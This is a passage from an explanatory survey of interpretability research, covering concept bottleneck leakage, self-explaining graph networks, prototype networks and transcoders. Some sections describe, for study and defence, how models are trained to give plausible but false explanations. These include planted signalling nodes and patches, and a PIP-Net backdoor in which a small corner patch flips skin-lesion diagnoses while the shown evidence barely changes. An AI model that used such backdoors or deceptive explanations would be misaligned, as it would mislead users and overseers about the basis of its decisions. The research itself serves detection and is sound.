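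recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the rule applies − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A recovery of 1 means the weight matters only in those places. They counted a weight as interpretable if the recovery was at least 0.75, switching the weight on everywhere else recovered at most 0.25, and the rule applied to at most half of the text. The rule also had to keep working on new text. By this standard, 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled in an OpenAI sparse model were interpretable, as were 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

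Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to explain, and this evidence does not depend on the search that Drori criticised. But most of the non-zero weights still had no reliable short rule, and a rule describes only the conditions under which a weight matters, not what it contributes to the algorithm.

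## Do models that reason through named concepts use those concepts as named?

The developers of a concept bottleneck model choose named concepts in advance and train one part of the network to match each, whereas researchers who study a finished transformer have to work out what each part represents. A model that grades arthritis from X-rays, for instance, might first estimate whether the image shows bone spurs and other signs that doctors look for, then calculate the severity from those estimates. If each estimate contains only what its name suggests, a doctor can read the reasons for a grade directly. But an estimate that predicts bone spurs perfectly can also contain other information, and the rest of the model may use that information instead.

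### Predicting the concepts, then the label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a model as

prediction = f(g(x))

The encoder g turns the input x into a score for each concept, usually between 0 and 1. The second stage, f, calculates the label from those scores alone. A user who notices a wrong concept can correct its score, and f then recalculates the label. There are three ways to train the two stages:

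- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns to predict the label from g's scores.
- In joint training, both learn at once, and the training minimises label error + λ × concept error. A small λ means that getting the concepts right matters little.

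In independent training, f receives g's scores only once the model is in use, so it can't learn to exploit anything unusual in them. Joint training also adjusts g to reduce the error in predicting the label, so g can learn to put information about the label into the concept scores.

Koh and colleagues found that all three kinds of model had about the same label error as an ordinary network. This result depends on the concepts covering most of what determines the label. Later researchers found much larger differences when the concepts left something out.

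### A perfectly accurate concept that explains nothing

Suppose half the animals in a dataset have stripes, and stripes are unrelated to the label. Joint training could still produce an encoder with the scores in this table.

| Striped? | Label | Score for "striped" | Prediction | Prediction after a user confirms the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
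| No | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an encoder gives striped animals a "striped" score of 0.9 or 0.8, and other animals 0.2 or 0.1. If we count any score above 0.5 as "striped", the encoder is always right about stripes. A flexible second stage can also get every label right, by answering 1 for scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and answering 0 for 0.8 and 0.1. The prediction then depends on the score called "striped" but not on whether the animal has stripes, so the named concept doesn't explain it. Models that select a few words as their evidence can have a similar flaw if their choice of words reveals the label.

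The last column shows what happens when a user confirms the model's answer about the concept, which sets the score to exactly 1 or 0. If f treats 1 like 0.9 and 0 like 0.1, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the user did not change the answer to "is it striped?" for any animal.

Researchers call this extra information leakage. They define it with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B and is zero when the two are unrelated. There are two kinds:

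- task leakage: I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)
- leakage between concepts: I(predicted concept 1; predicted concept 2) > I(true concept 1; true concept 2)

In the example, the label has two equally common values, so one bit of information is enough to determine it. The predicted concept contains that one bit of information about the label, while the true concept contains none.

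In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but allows it to contain other information. They point out that in the worst case, the part of the network assigned to one concept could encode the entire input.

### The first evidence

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) used heat maps to find which parts of an image each concept score depended on, and reported that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Heat maps can be wrong about what a network uses, as Zhou and colleagues found with their planted watermarks, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds.

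*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that concept scores encoded information beyond the concepts. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), the 2021 paper showed this for sequential training, where the encoder never learns from the label. A score also reflects how certain the encoder is, and whatever makes an image easy or hard to judge may be related to the label. The 2022 paper uses toy datasets to show that concepts that are uninformative about the label can still lead to accurate predictions of it.

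### Measuring and reducing leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn the first definition into a score between 0 and 1:

task leakage score = [I(predicted concept; label) − I(true concept; label)] ÷ total uncertainty about the label

They count negative values as zero and average over the concepts. The "striped" example gets the maximum score of 1. A similar formula measures leakage between pairs of concepts.

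Experiments by Parisini and colleagues show why accuracy can't replace such a score. Two jointly trained models had 100% accuracy for both concepts and labels on computer-generated images of simple objects. Their training differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model still got every label right, while the second model's accuracy fell to about 33%. Across eight versions of their datasets, the correlation between the task leakage score and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

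The task leakage score measures one concept at a time, so it can miss information that concepts carry together. If two concepts' scores determined the label only jointly, like the two coins in the earlier example, the score would be zero even though f could be right every time. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that would detect this. They train one classifier to predict the label from all the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together, then compare how uncertain the two are. On synthetic data with 30 levels of built-in leakage, their estimates generally fell as the leakage did, although a few were negative, which is impossible for the quantity they were estimating.

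Parisini and colleagues also looked for causes of leakage. It rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed a large share of the concepts, and in 7 of 9 when the second stage was linear but the true rule was not. The second result is a problem because developers often choose a linear second stage so that people can read its weights. When leakage occurs, those weights multiply scores that no longer mean what their names suggest.

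The simplest remedy is to train the stages independently and round every score to 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition. Rounding alone may not be enough. Makonnen and colleagues report that Mahinpei's team still found leakage with rounded concepts, though it was weaker. The encoder's mistakes can be related to the label, and a second stage trained on its outputs can learn to use them.

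Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty that pulls each concept's internal value towards one fixed number when the concept is present and another when it is absent. In the "striped" example, this would push the scores of 0.9 and 0.8 together and remove the difference that f relied on. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) penalises task leakage directly and uses a more flexible second stage so that accurate predictions depend less on leakage. The paper reports a better balance of accuracy and leakage than competing methods. But a language model wrote the concepts and other models scored each example for those concepts, so the "true" concepts in the paper's leakage measure are also model outputs.

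### Robots and Sudoku boards

Leakage is hard to study in real datasets because people disagree about concepts, get them wrong and leave some out. To avoid this, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built two synthetic benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters*. In the first, a model must classify a small picture of a cartoon robot as a "Glorp" or a "Drent". The true rule adds points for features such as a round head, antennae and pointy feet, and subtracts points for knees and elbows. In the second, a model must say whether a picture of a completed Sudoku board shows a valid one. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true.

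With the right list of robot concepts, the standard concept bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy rose to 92.0% when the researchers corrected its concepts, so in this setting the concepts worked as intended.

The researchers then used the concepts an annotator might plausibly list. The training robots had only six of the ten kinds of foot, so this list named those six instead of "pointy" and "flat". In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the other four kinds, so all six foot concepts were false for them. Because the list had no concept for these feet, the standard model was right about only 77% of these robots even with every concept corrected, compared with 92% of the rest.

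The researchers compared four designs on this incomplete list. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. ProbCBM uses a probability distribution over such lists. ECBM, an energy-based model, learns to score how well images, concepts and labels fit together.

| Model | Task leakage | Leakage between concepts | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after corrections |
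|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% | 84.3% |

*Results from Skirzyński and colleagues. The leakage scores come from a single training run, and the accuracies are averages over ten.*

ECBM has the best leakage score of the four models, with almost no apparent leakage, but its concepts give the worst explanation of its predictions. Until a user makes a correction, ECBM predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image. Its concept scores play no part in that prediction, so they don't need to contain extra information about the label.

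A high task leakage score can also be misleading. To test whether the models used the leaked information, the researchers "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounding its concept scores to yes or no, as in the last column of the "striped" table. This did not change the standard model's accuracy, even though its task leakage score was 0.052. The score measures what information someone could extract from the concept predictions, and this model's second stage evidently did not rely on that information. On the robots selected for correction, the same rounding cut the accuracy of CEM and ProbCBM by about 18 percentage points, so those two models did depend on something beyond the yes-or-no answers.

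The standard design also failed this test when software, instead of people, labelled the concepts. With labels from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, using the standard model's own rounded answers lowered accuracy on the selected robots by 11.3 points, and using the true answers lowered it by 14.7. The effect was similar on photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% in a model with automatically labelled concepts, but raised it from 39.6% to 70.6% in a model with concepts labelled by people. Someone who chose between these two models by their uncorrected accuracy alone would therefore pick the one that used its concepts less as named. The bird results come from one training run, but the differences are large.

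The Sudoku benchmark tests how many boards a model can classify if it must be 99% accurate on those and can leave the rest to a person. On clear images, the standard concept model classified 80% of the boards and an ordinary network only 3%, probably because the concept model could learn the 27 checks separately from the rule that combines them. Although concept accuracy fell just 5.2 points on blurrier images, from 97.5% to 92.3%, the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%, and the concept model classified only 59% of the boards.

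A wrong concept is a different problem from leakage. If the model wrongly predicts that row 5 contains a repeated digit and rejects the board for that reason, "row 5 is invalid" is a faithful explanation even though it is false. A person can find the mistake by checking the row. With leakage, a person can check every concept, find them all correct and still not know why the model gave its answer.

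### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can think of every relevant concept in advance. For example, a model that can't detect scales will struggle to recognise reptiles. If the second stage receives only the listed concepts, training can't supply the missing information, so an accurate model must get it to the second stage some other way.

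He supports this with an experiment on bird photographs, using only 22 concepts. An independently trained model was 47.6% accurate. A hybrid model, which passed 500 unnamed values to the second stage along with the 22 concepts, was 73.3% accurate and predicted the concepts almost as well as the independent model. It also improved when users corrected its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga achieved this by adding an intervention loss to the training, which is the label error when every listed concept is set to its true value. This trains the model to give the right answer when the concepts are correct, so it learns to respond to them.

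He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the extra values contain all the information about the label that the concepts leave out. Localisation means that the information a concept provides about the label stays in the part of the model that a correction changes.

Espinosa Zarlenga responds to the objection that leakage makes a model less interpretable by noting that critics rarely define interpretability, so nobody can test the claim. He compared the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid model with those in the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two independent models share when they start from different random weights. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was only 2.0. He argues that if the independent model counts as interpretable, the hybrid should too.

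The comparison is good evidence that the hybrid model uses the listed concepts in a sensible way, but it leaves out how much the other values contribute in total. Five concepts with weights of 1 can add at most 5 to a species' score, while 500 unnamed values of size 1 with weights of only 0.02 can add 10. The list of concepts cannot show what accounts for the 26-point gain in accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the hybrid's explanations are partial. He argues that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, so it loses much accuracy without explaining more. This seems to confuse explaining the model with explaining the data, a distinction Chen and colleagues draw. In an independent model with rounded concepts, the 22 concepts can't explain why a bird belongs to its species, but they can fully explain the model's second-stage guess,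 because nothing else reaches that stage. Its explanation is therefore more complete than the hybrid's.

Whether accurate predictions or understandable ones matter more depends on how the model is used. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, which is how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. A model that picks up signs of spread will recommend better treatments than one that ignores them. But a doctor who sees only the concepts won't know that the recommendation also depends on those signs, and may correct the grade without realising what else the correction changes.

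### When correct information makes the answer worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that his two conditions don't make corrections safe. However closely a model satisfies them, correcting a concept can increase the model's error by any amount.

Suppose, for example, that the label is whether an animal has stripes, and the encoder gets "striped" wrong for 5% of animals. An unnamed value is 1 for exactly those animals and 0 for the rest, and the second stage has learned to reverse the concept whenever that value is 1, so the model is always right. If a user corrects one of the encoder's mistakes, the unnamed value is still 1, so the second stage reverses the corrected concept and gives the wrong label. Both conditions hold here. The unnamed value adds no information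 about the label once the true concept is known, and the concept's score contains all of the concept's information about the label, given the unnamed value.

The proof contradicts the earlier paper less than it might seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept scores alone could guarantee useful corrections, because the second stage matters too. He relied on the intervention loss to train that stage properly. The new paper's experiments challenge his position more than the proof does, because they test that loss.

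The intervention loss covers only the case in which a user has corrected every concept, but real users correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, the models did slightly better after all 50 corrections than before any. Yet in 91% of the orders, the average error at some point rose above its level before any corrections. A partly corrected list can combine values that the second stage never received together in training, such as a new value for one concept and old values for others that usually change with it.

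That percentage counts even a tiny increase as harm, and the increases were mostly small. The worst point in an order raised the loss by 0.0054 on average, whereas models trained without the intervention loss ended up 0.0198 worse after all 50 corrections. Verghese and colleagues reduced the 0.0054 to 0.0004 by adding another penalty for any further correction that increases the error. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm tended to be greater when the concepts left out more of what determined the species, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary.

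### Is a good response to corrections an explanation?

Espinosa Zarlenga treats how a model responds to corrections as a practical test of whether it uses its concepts properly. Parisini and colleagues point out that leakage has occurred if true concepts make a model's predictions worse, but that a model can improve with corrections and still have leakage.

ECBM's accuracy on the robots rose by 10 points after its concepts were corrected, although none of its original predictions had come from those concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained an ordinary network with the intervention loss but without training it to predict concepts. During part of the training, he set 22 units in one layer to the true concept values. The finished network responded well to corrections of those units, even though the rest of the layer could still pass any information to the output.

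Correcting a concept shows what the model predicts once someone has supplied that concept. A good response to corrections may be enough for a radiologist who plans to check the concepts anyway, but it isn't enough for a patient who asks why the model recommended a treatment, because the patient wants to know about the prediction it made before any correction.

Rounding a model's concept scores to its own answers is a better test of the original prediction, because it removes the extra information in the scores without changing the model's answer on any named concept. Rounding would not be enough for the hybrid model, because it leaves that model's 500 unnamed values unchanged. To test the hybrid model, a researcher could keep a bird's concept scores and swap in the unnamed values from another bird with the same 22 concepts. If the predicted species changed, the named concepts were not the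 whole reason for the original prediction.

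## Can a self-explaining model be right and still give false reasons?

A concept bottleneck model can explain itself only with concepts that someone listed in advance. A self-explaining model avoids this by choosing its own evidence for each input. One part of the model selects a piece of the input, and another part makes the prediction from that piece alone. The model shows the user this piece as its explanation, but the rest of the input can still affect the prediction. The part that selects the evidence reads the whole input, and its choice can reveal the answer to the part that predicts.

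### Signalling the label with an irrelevant node

The problem is easy to see in graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. It then combines the final lists to classify the whole graph.

A self-explaining graph network has an extractor e and a classifier g:

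prediction = g(e(G))

The extractor gives each node in the graph G a relevance score from 0 to 1, and the high-scoring nodes form the explanation. Developers train both parts together to predict the label, usually with a penalty for selecting many nodes.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes how a self-explaining model can be perfectly accurate and still mislead its users. Each graph in the paper's synthetic dataset has up to 100 red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones, and 0 otherwise.

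| Graph | Node the extractor selects | Classifier's answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 red, 20 blue, 1 green, 1 violet | Green | 0 | 0 |
| 20 red, 30 blue, 1 green, 1 violet | Violet | 1 | 1 |

The extractor determines whether red or blue nodes are more common and selects the green or violet node accordingly. The classifier has learned that green means 0 and violet means 1. Every graph contains both a green and a violet node, so only the extractor's choice between them indicates the label. This is similar to leakage in concept models. A user shown the violet node would conclude that it led to the prediction, which actually depended on the red and blue nodes. The code is also arbitrary, since the model would be just as accurate if green meant 1 and violet meant 0, but its explanations would be reversed.

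Azzolin and colleagues prove that a model like this can achieve the best possible value of the training objective in five published designs. Their theorem assumes that the graph fully determines the label and that every graph contains the same set of signalling nodes, one for each class. It also assumes that the extractor gives all-or-nothing scores and selects at least one node.

The size penalty makes the problem worse by favoring smaller explanations. Suppose the penalty is λ times the share of nodes selected. In a graph of 52 nodes, the penalty is λ/52 for selecting only the violet node and 50λ/52 for selecting all 50 red and blue nodes. Both models predict perfectly, so the misleading one, which selects the violet node, has the lower total loss. An extended version of the theorem covers signals made of several nodes, which can vary from graph to graph. Selecting such a signal scores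 at least as well as selecting the true explanation whenever the signal is no larger.

The theorem establishes that such models exist and that the training objective doesn't rule them out. It doesn't show how often training produces one.

### Planted and accidental false explanations

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether real networks can learn such a code by training them to do so. They chose an irrelevant explanation for each class and replaced the usual penalties with a penalty for selecting anything else. The table gives the results for GSAT, one of the five designs.

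| Task | Planted explanation | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with planted explanations | Match with planted explanation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More blue or red nodes | Green or violet node | 100% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Two background patches | 94.7% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Whether a molecule causes mutations | Hydrogen or carbon atoms | 80.6% | 79.6% | 95.0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Comma or full stop | 84.0% | 82.6% | 97.2% |

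*Results from Azzolin and colleagues.*

The attack also worked on two other designs, DIR and SMGNN. It did poorly only with SMGNN on the film reviews, where the match was 59%, probably because the test sentences were much shorter than the training ones. On the digits, DIR's accuracy rose from 41.8% to 94.7%, so signalling the label can make a task easier to learn.

A false explanation can also look sensible. In another experiment, the researchers coloured two corners of each digit image to match its label, and trained the networks to highlight only the digit. The networks highlighted almost exactly what a person would choose. But when the researchers changed the colours to those of a different digit, accuracy fell from about 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. Blacking out the digit also reduced accuracy, to about 9%, so the networks used both the digit and the colours. The explanation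 correctly included the digit but omitted the colours, even though changing them could change the prediction.

These attacks require control over training, which a company selling access to its own model would have. But false explanations also appeared when Azzolin and colleagues trained networks without deliberately planting them. SMGNN highlighted background patches in the digit images while averaging 86.8% accuracy. In one run on the film reviews, DIR selected the comma and full stop for negative reviews and often chose words such as "and" or "of" for positive ones.

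The researchers chose settings that favoured short explanations, so these results may overstate how often the problem occurs in practice. For example, DIR always selects a fixed share of the nodes, and they reduced that share from 60% to 10% for the reviews. Other networks gave better explanations. GSAT highlighted the digits along with some background, and SMGNN picked out emotional words in the reviews. On the reviews, GSAT selected every word, so its explanation left nothing out but was not very informative.

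### Why common tests miss the problem

Researchers usually check such explanations by changing the graph and running the model again. A sufficiency test keeps the explanation and changes the rest. If the prediction changes, the explanation left out something important. A necessity test changes the explanation itself, and if the prediction stays the same, the explanation wasn't needed.

Azzolin and colleagues applied several of these tests to the models with planted explanations. A perfect test would have rejected every explanation.

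| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: delete everything else | 12–32% | 65–93% | 8–51% |
| Sufficiency: delete random edges elsewhere | 0–11% | 99% | 4–14% |
| Sufficiency: swap the rest with another graph's | 0–3% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Necessity: delete the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 9–44% |
| New test (EST) | 48–49% | 100% | 49–62% |

*Share of false explanations that each test rejected, across three designs. Results from Azzolin and colleagues.*

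The example with coloured nodes shows what goes wrong. Deleting edges doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes. The swap test takes its replacement from a graph with the same label, so the more common colour usually stays the same too. Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, and this tie counts as class 0, so the prediction stays 0.

Necessity tests have a more basic flaw, which is that they don't check why the extractor selected a node. Deleting the violet node removes the signal the classifier uses, so the prediction changes and the explanation counts as necessary. But the extractor selected that node because of the red and blue ones.

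The researchers' new test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), looks for the worst case:

EST = largest change in the prediction over all graphs that contain the explanation and are part of the original graph

In the graph with 30 blue nodes and 20 red ones, we can keep the violet node and delete 15 blue ones. Red nodes then outnumber blue ones, so the prediction changes and the explanation fails. A complete search would find every false explanation in this example.

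A complete search is impossible for large graphs, so the researchers tried 50 random deletions, each removing about half of the other nodes. If a graph has 70 blue nodes and 30 red ones, this leaves roughly 35 and 15, so a random deletion will almost never reverse the majority. That probably explains much of why EST rejected only about half of the false explanations. With more samples, the share rose to about 65% for GSAT. Searching specifically for damaging deletions might reject more false explanations, like the adversarial tests researchers have proposed for circuits.

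A test that rejected everything would also score well in the table. The researchers therefore trained models whose explanations contained all the relevant nodes. EST rejected 1% to 7% of these explanations, while the swap test rejected 35% to 93%, so the swap test's 99% on the digits is much less impressive than it looks. EST also distinguished between the models trained without planted explanations. On the digits, it rejected 99.5% of SMGNN's explanations and 2.4% of GSAT's.

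An explanation can pass EST without being informative, because one that contains the whole graph always passes. EST can also reject a faithful explanation if deleting nodes produces a graph unlike any in the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider it worse to miss a deceptive explanation.

### When the smallest explanation says too little

Short explanations can fail even without a secret code. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the classifier gives the right label for any graph it receives, including a small piece of one, so it can't use a violet node as a code for class 1. The paper proves that, under this assumption, a perfectly trained model with all-or-nothing scores gives as its explanation the smallest piece of the graph that leads to the same prediction.

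An explanation that is sufficient for the model's answer can still score zero for faithfulness. Suppose the label is whether a graph has any edges, and a particular graph has ten. An explanation consisting of one edge is fully sufficient, because one edge is enough for the answer "yes". But deleting that edge leaves nine others, so the answer doesn't change and the explanation's necessity is zero. The paper combines sufficiency and necessity with a harmonic mean, which is zero if either score is zero.

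This verdict seems too harsh, since the edge is enough for the answer. Zhou and colleagues found the same difficulty with two sufficient features. A stronger objection is that two different classifiers can give identical explanations. Suppose a second classifier checks whether every node has an edge. For a triangle, both classifiers output "yes", and the smallest explanation for both is a single edge. That edge connects only two of the nodes, so it can't show that the second classifier also depends on the third. EST can distinguish the classifiers because, if we keep the edge and the third node but delete the other two edges, only the second classifier's output changes.

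The same thing happened with the coloured nodes. In one ordinary run, GSAT usually selected a single blue node for class 1 and a single red node for class 0. One blue node and no red ones is a blue majority, so this explanation leads to the right answer by itself. But a user couldn't learn from it that the model compares the numbers of red and blue nodes.

For some tasks, the smallest explanation is a good one. Azzolin and colleagues prove that when the label depends on whether a graph contains a certain pattern, such as a ring of atoms, the smallest explanation for a "yes" remains sufficient however the rest of the graph changes. Self-explaining graph networks are therefore better suited to detecting a pattern than to counting nodes or checking that every node meets some condition.

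### Birds that look like cars

Prototype networks, such as Rudin's bird classifier, also present their own evidence. The network stores each prototype as a list of numbers it computed from part of a training image, and it shows the user that part of the image.

To test how much the prototype pictures matter, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, trained a prototype network called ProtoViT to recognise bird species, then replaced every prototype with the most similar part they could find in a collection of car photographs. After some further training, the accuracy of the three versions they tested fell from 87.2% to 85.7%, from 86.1% to 83.6%, and from 84.5% to 77.8%. One explanation matched a bird's eye to a car's headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

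The network does represent the eye and the headlight with similar lists of numbers, so the score is a real step in the computation. But we don't know what the network matched, and we might not have noticed this if it had paired the eye with the eye of another bird instead of a headlight.

The experiment shows that a network's high accuracy is not evidence that its prototype pictures explain its predictions in the way they appear to. It doesn't show that ordinary prototypes are irrelevant, because the network had learned its features from birds before the swap, and the researchers searched for car parts that would imitate the original prototypes.

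Baniecki and Biecek also hid a backdoor in PIP-Net, another prototype network, which classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. They trained it to change its answer when a small patch appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping its displayed evidence nearly the same. In the most successful version, the patch changed 91% of the predictions, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. In a variant of the attack, the model instead highlighted misleading new evidence for the changed diagnosis.

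PIP-Net doesn't copy its prototypes from training images, so the car swap wouldn't work on it. The swap also wouldn't work on a concept bottleneck model, whose concepts come from labels, although leakage can still make those concepts misleading.

### Limiting what each part of the image can reveal

The region a prototype network highlights may also differ from the region it used. By the last layers of a deep network, the numbers for one location can depend on most of the image. In ResNet-50, a common image network, they can depend on an area of 427 by 427 pixels. Software may then draw a much smaller box around the location and present it as the evidence.

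Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, fix this with Proto-BagNet, which computes each similarity score from a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels, so the score can depend only on the displayed patch. This would also prevent a code like the one in the graph networks, because the numbers for a patch can't contain information about the rest of the image.

The researchers trained the model to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans of 496 by 496 pixels. For each of its ten prototypes, the model uses the five most similar patches. When they blacked out everything except these patches, which could cover at most 22% of the scan, the model's AUC stayed at 0.992. AUC is a measure of accuracy for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they also blacked out patches that matched a disease prototype, the predicted probability of drusen fell by 0.42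 on average in scans that had drusen.

An eye specialist recognised something medically meaningful in each of the five disease prototypes. In 40 scans annotated by a specialist, about 84% of the patches matched to these prototypes contained drusen. However, the model found only 94.0% of the scans with drusen, while an ordinary prototype network found 99.6%. Drusen are also small enough to fit inside a patch, but the signs of some other diseases aren't.

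Proto-BagNet makes it much clearer where the evidence is, but not what makes two patches match.

### Training a model on the changes that will test it

Many removal tests give a model inputs unlike any in its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose training the model on the same kinds of changes that the test will make. They call an explanation faithful, for a specified set of changes, if it meets two conditions:

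- Agreement: the explanation predicts how much each change will affect the output, to within a chosen tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included changes of that kind.

For instance, if a word adds 2 to the score of the model's answer according to an explanation, hiding the word should lower the score by about 2. This test requires a model that has learned to deal with hidden words. This definition is easier to test than one based on "the model's actual reasoning", but an explanation that is faithful for one set of changes may not be faithful for another.

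The researchers, who work at Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to meet these conditions. It learns by predicting hidden words. During training, a special mask token replaces a random share of the text, from none to all of it, so the model is trained on inputs with masked words. Most language models learn only to predict the next word and have no such token.

This deals with one major weakness of removal tests, but masking hides a word rather than removing it from the sentence. In "Paris is the capital of France", the model could easily predict "France" from the other words, so masking it might change little even if the model relies on the word when it is visible. The test measures what a word adds to its context, much like the version of Shapley values that keeps the correlations between features.

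Steerling-8B also uses integrated gradients, rather than simple masking, to calculate a word's importance. This method moves the numbers that represent the word in small steps from those of the mask to those of the actual word, and adds up the effects on the output. Training uses only masks and real words, so the model was not trained on the mixtures in between, although Madsen and colleagues describe them as states it was trained on.

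Training on altered inputs may be harder for graph networks. Azzolin and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to train a separate classifier on randomly chosen parts of each input. If we delete blue nodes from a graph, the right label may change from 1 to 0, so training the classifier to give the original label would teach it the wrong rule. A language model doesn't have this problem, because the right answer for a masked word is still the original word.

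### Explaining a language model with 33,000 concepts

Steerling-8B also explains its outputs through named concepts. Before choosing a word, it splits its final internal state into known concepts, unknown concepts that it learned without names, and a remainder. Each part contributes to the word's score:

score of a word = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Suppose the word "guilty" has a score of 5, with 2.5 from "criminal law", 1 from "court reporting", 1 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. These contributions are exact because the last step of the model is linear. If we set the contribution of "criminal law" to zero and keep everything else fixed, the score falls by 2.5.

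The exact total is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave out, so the parts always add up. If "criminal law" had contributed only 0.5, the remainder would have been 2.5 and the total would still be 5. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large remainder would make the explanation exact but useless. They discourage large remainders by randomly dropping the remainder during training, and they say a good explanation must include how much it leaves out.

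To get the concepts, the researchers used language models to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. People then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the concept names fitted the words most strongly associated with each concept. The automatic names scored 3.98, names written by other people scored 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less. These results are encouraging, but the ratings covered only 34 concepts and tested whether the names fitted the labelled text, not whether the trained model used each concept as named.

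The approach seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, the loss in prediction quality did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

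Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. An ordinary transformer computes the strength of each concept, and the list of concepts doesn't explain how. Leakage is still possible too. In their example, the concept "sports" also contains information about gender, so even an exact figure for "sports" could hide the effect of gender on the choice of word.

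## If a readable translation reproduces a model's internal states, does it explain them?

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B from the start to compute named concepts. Most large language models have no such concepts, so researchers often train a second network to reproduce a model's internal states in a form people can understand. They judge the second network largely by how closely it reproduces those states. But two networks can compute the same numbers in different ways, and a text can contain enough information to rebuild an internal state and still be wrong about what that state does.

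### Replacing layers with readable ones

Between its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each word's information separately and whose units often do several jobs. A transcoder is a network that takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output. It usually has many more units than the layer, but only a few are active at once, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Researchers call these units features, although elsewhere the word usually means a model's inputs. Training minimises

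reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

where the sparsity penalty grows as more features become active.

A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Their largest, for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active for each token.

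Substituting the transcoder for all the feed-forward layers produces a replacement model. In a smaller, 18-layer language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The researchers excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate this figure.

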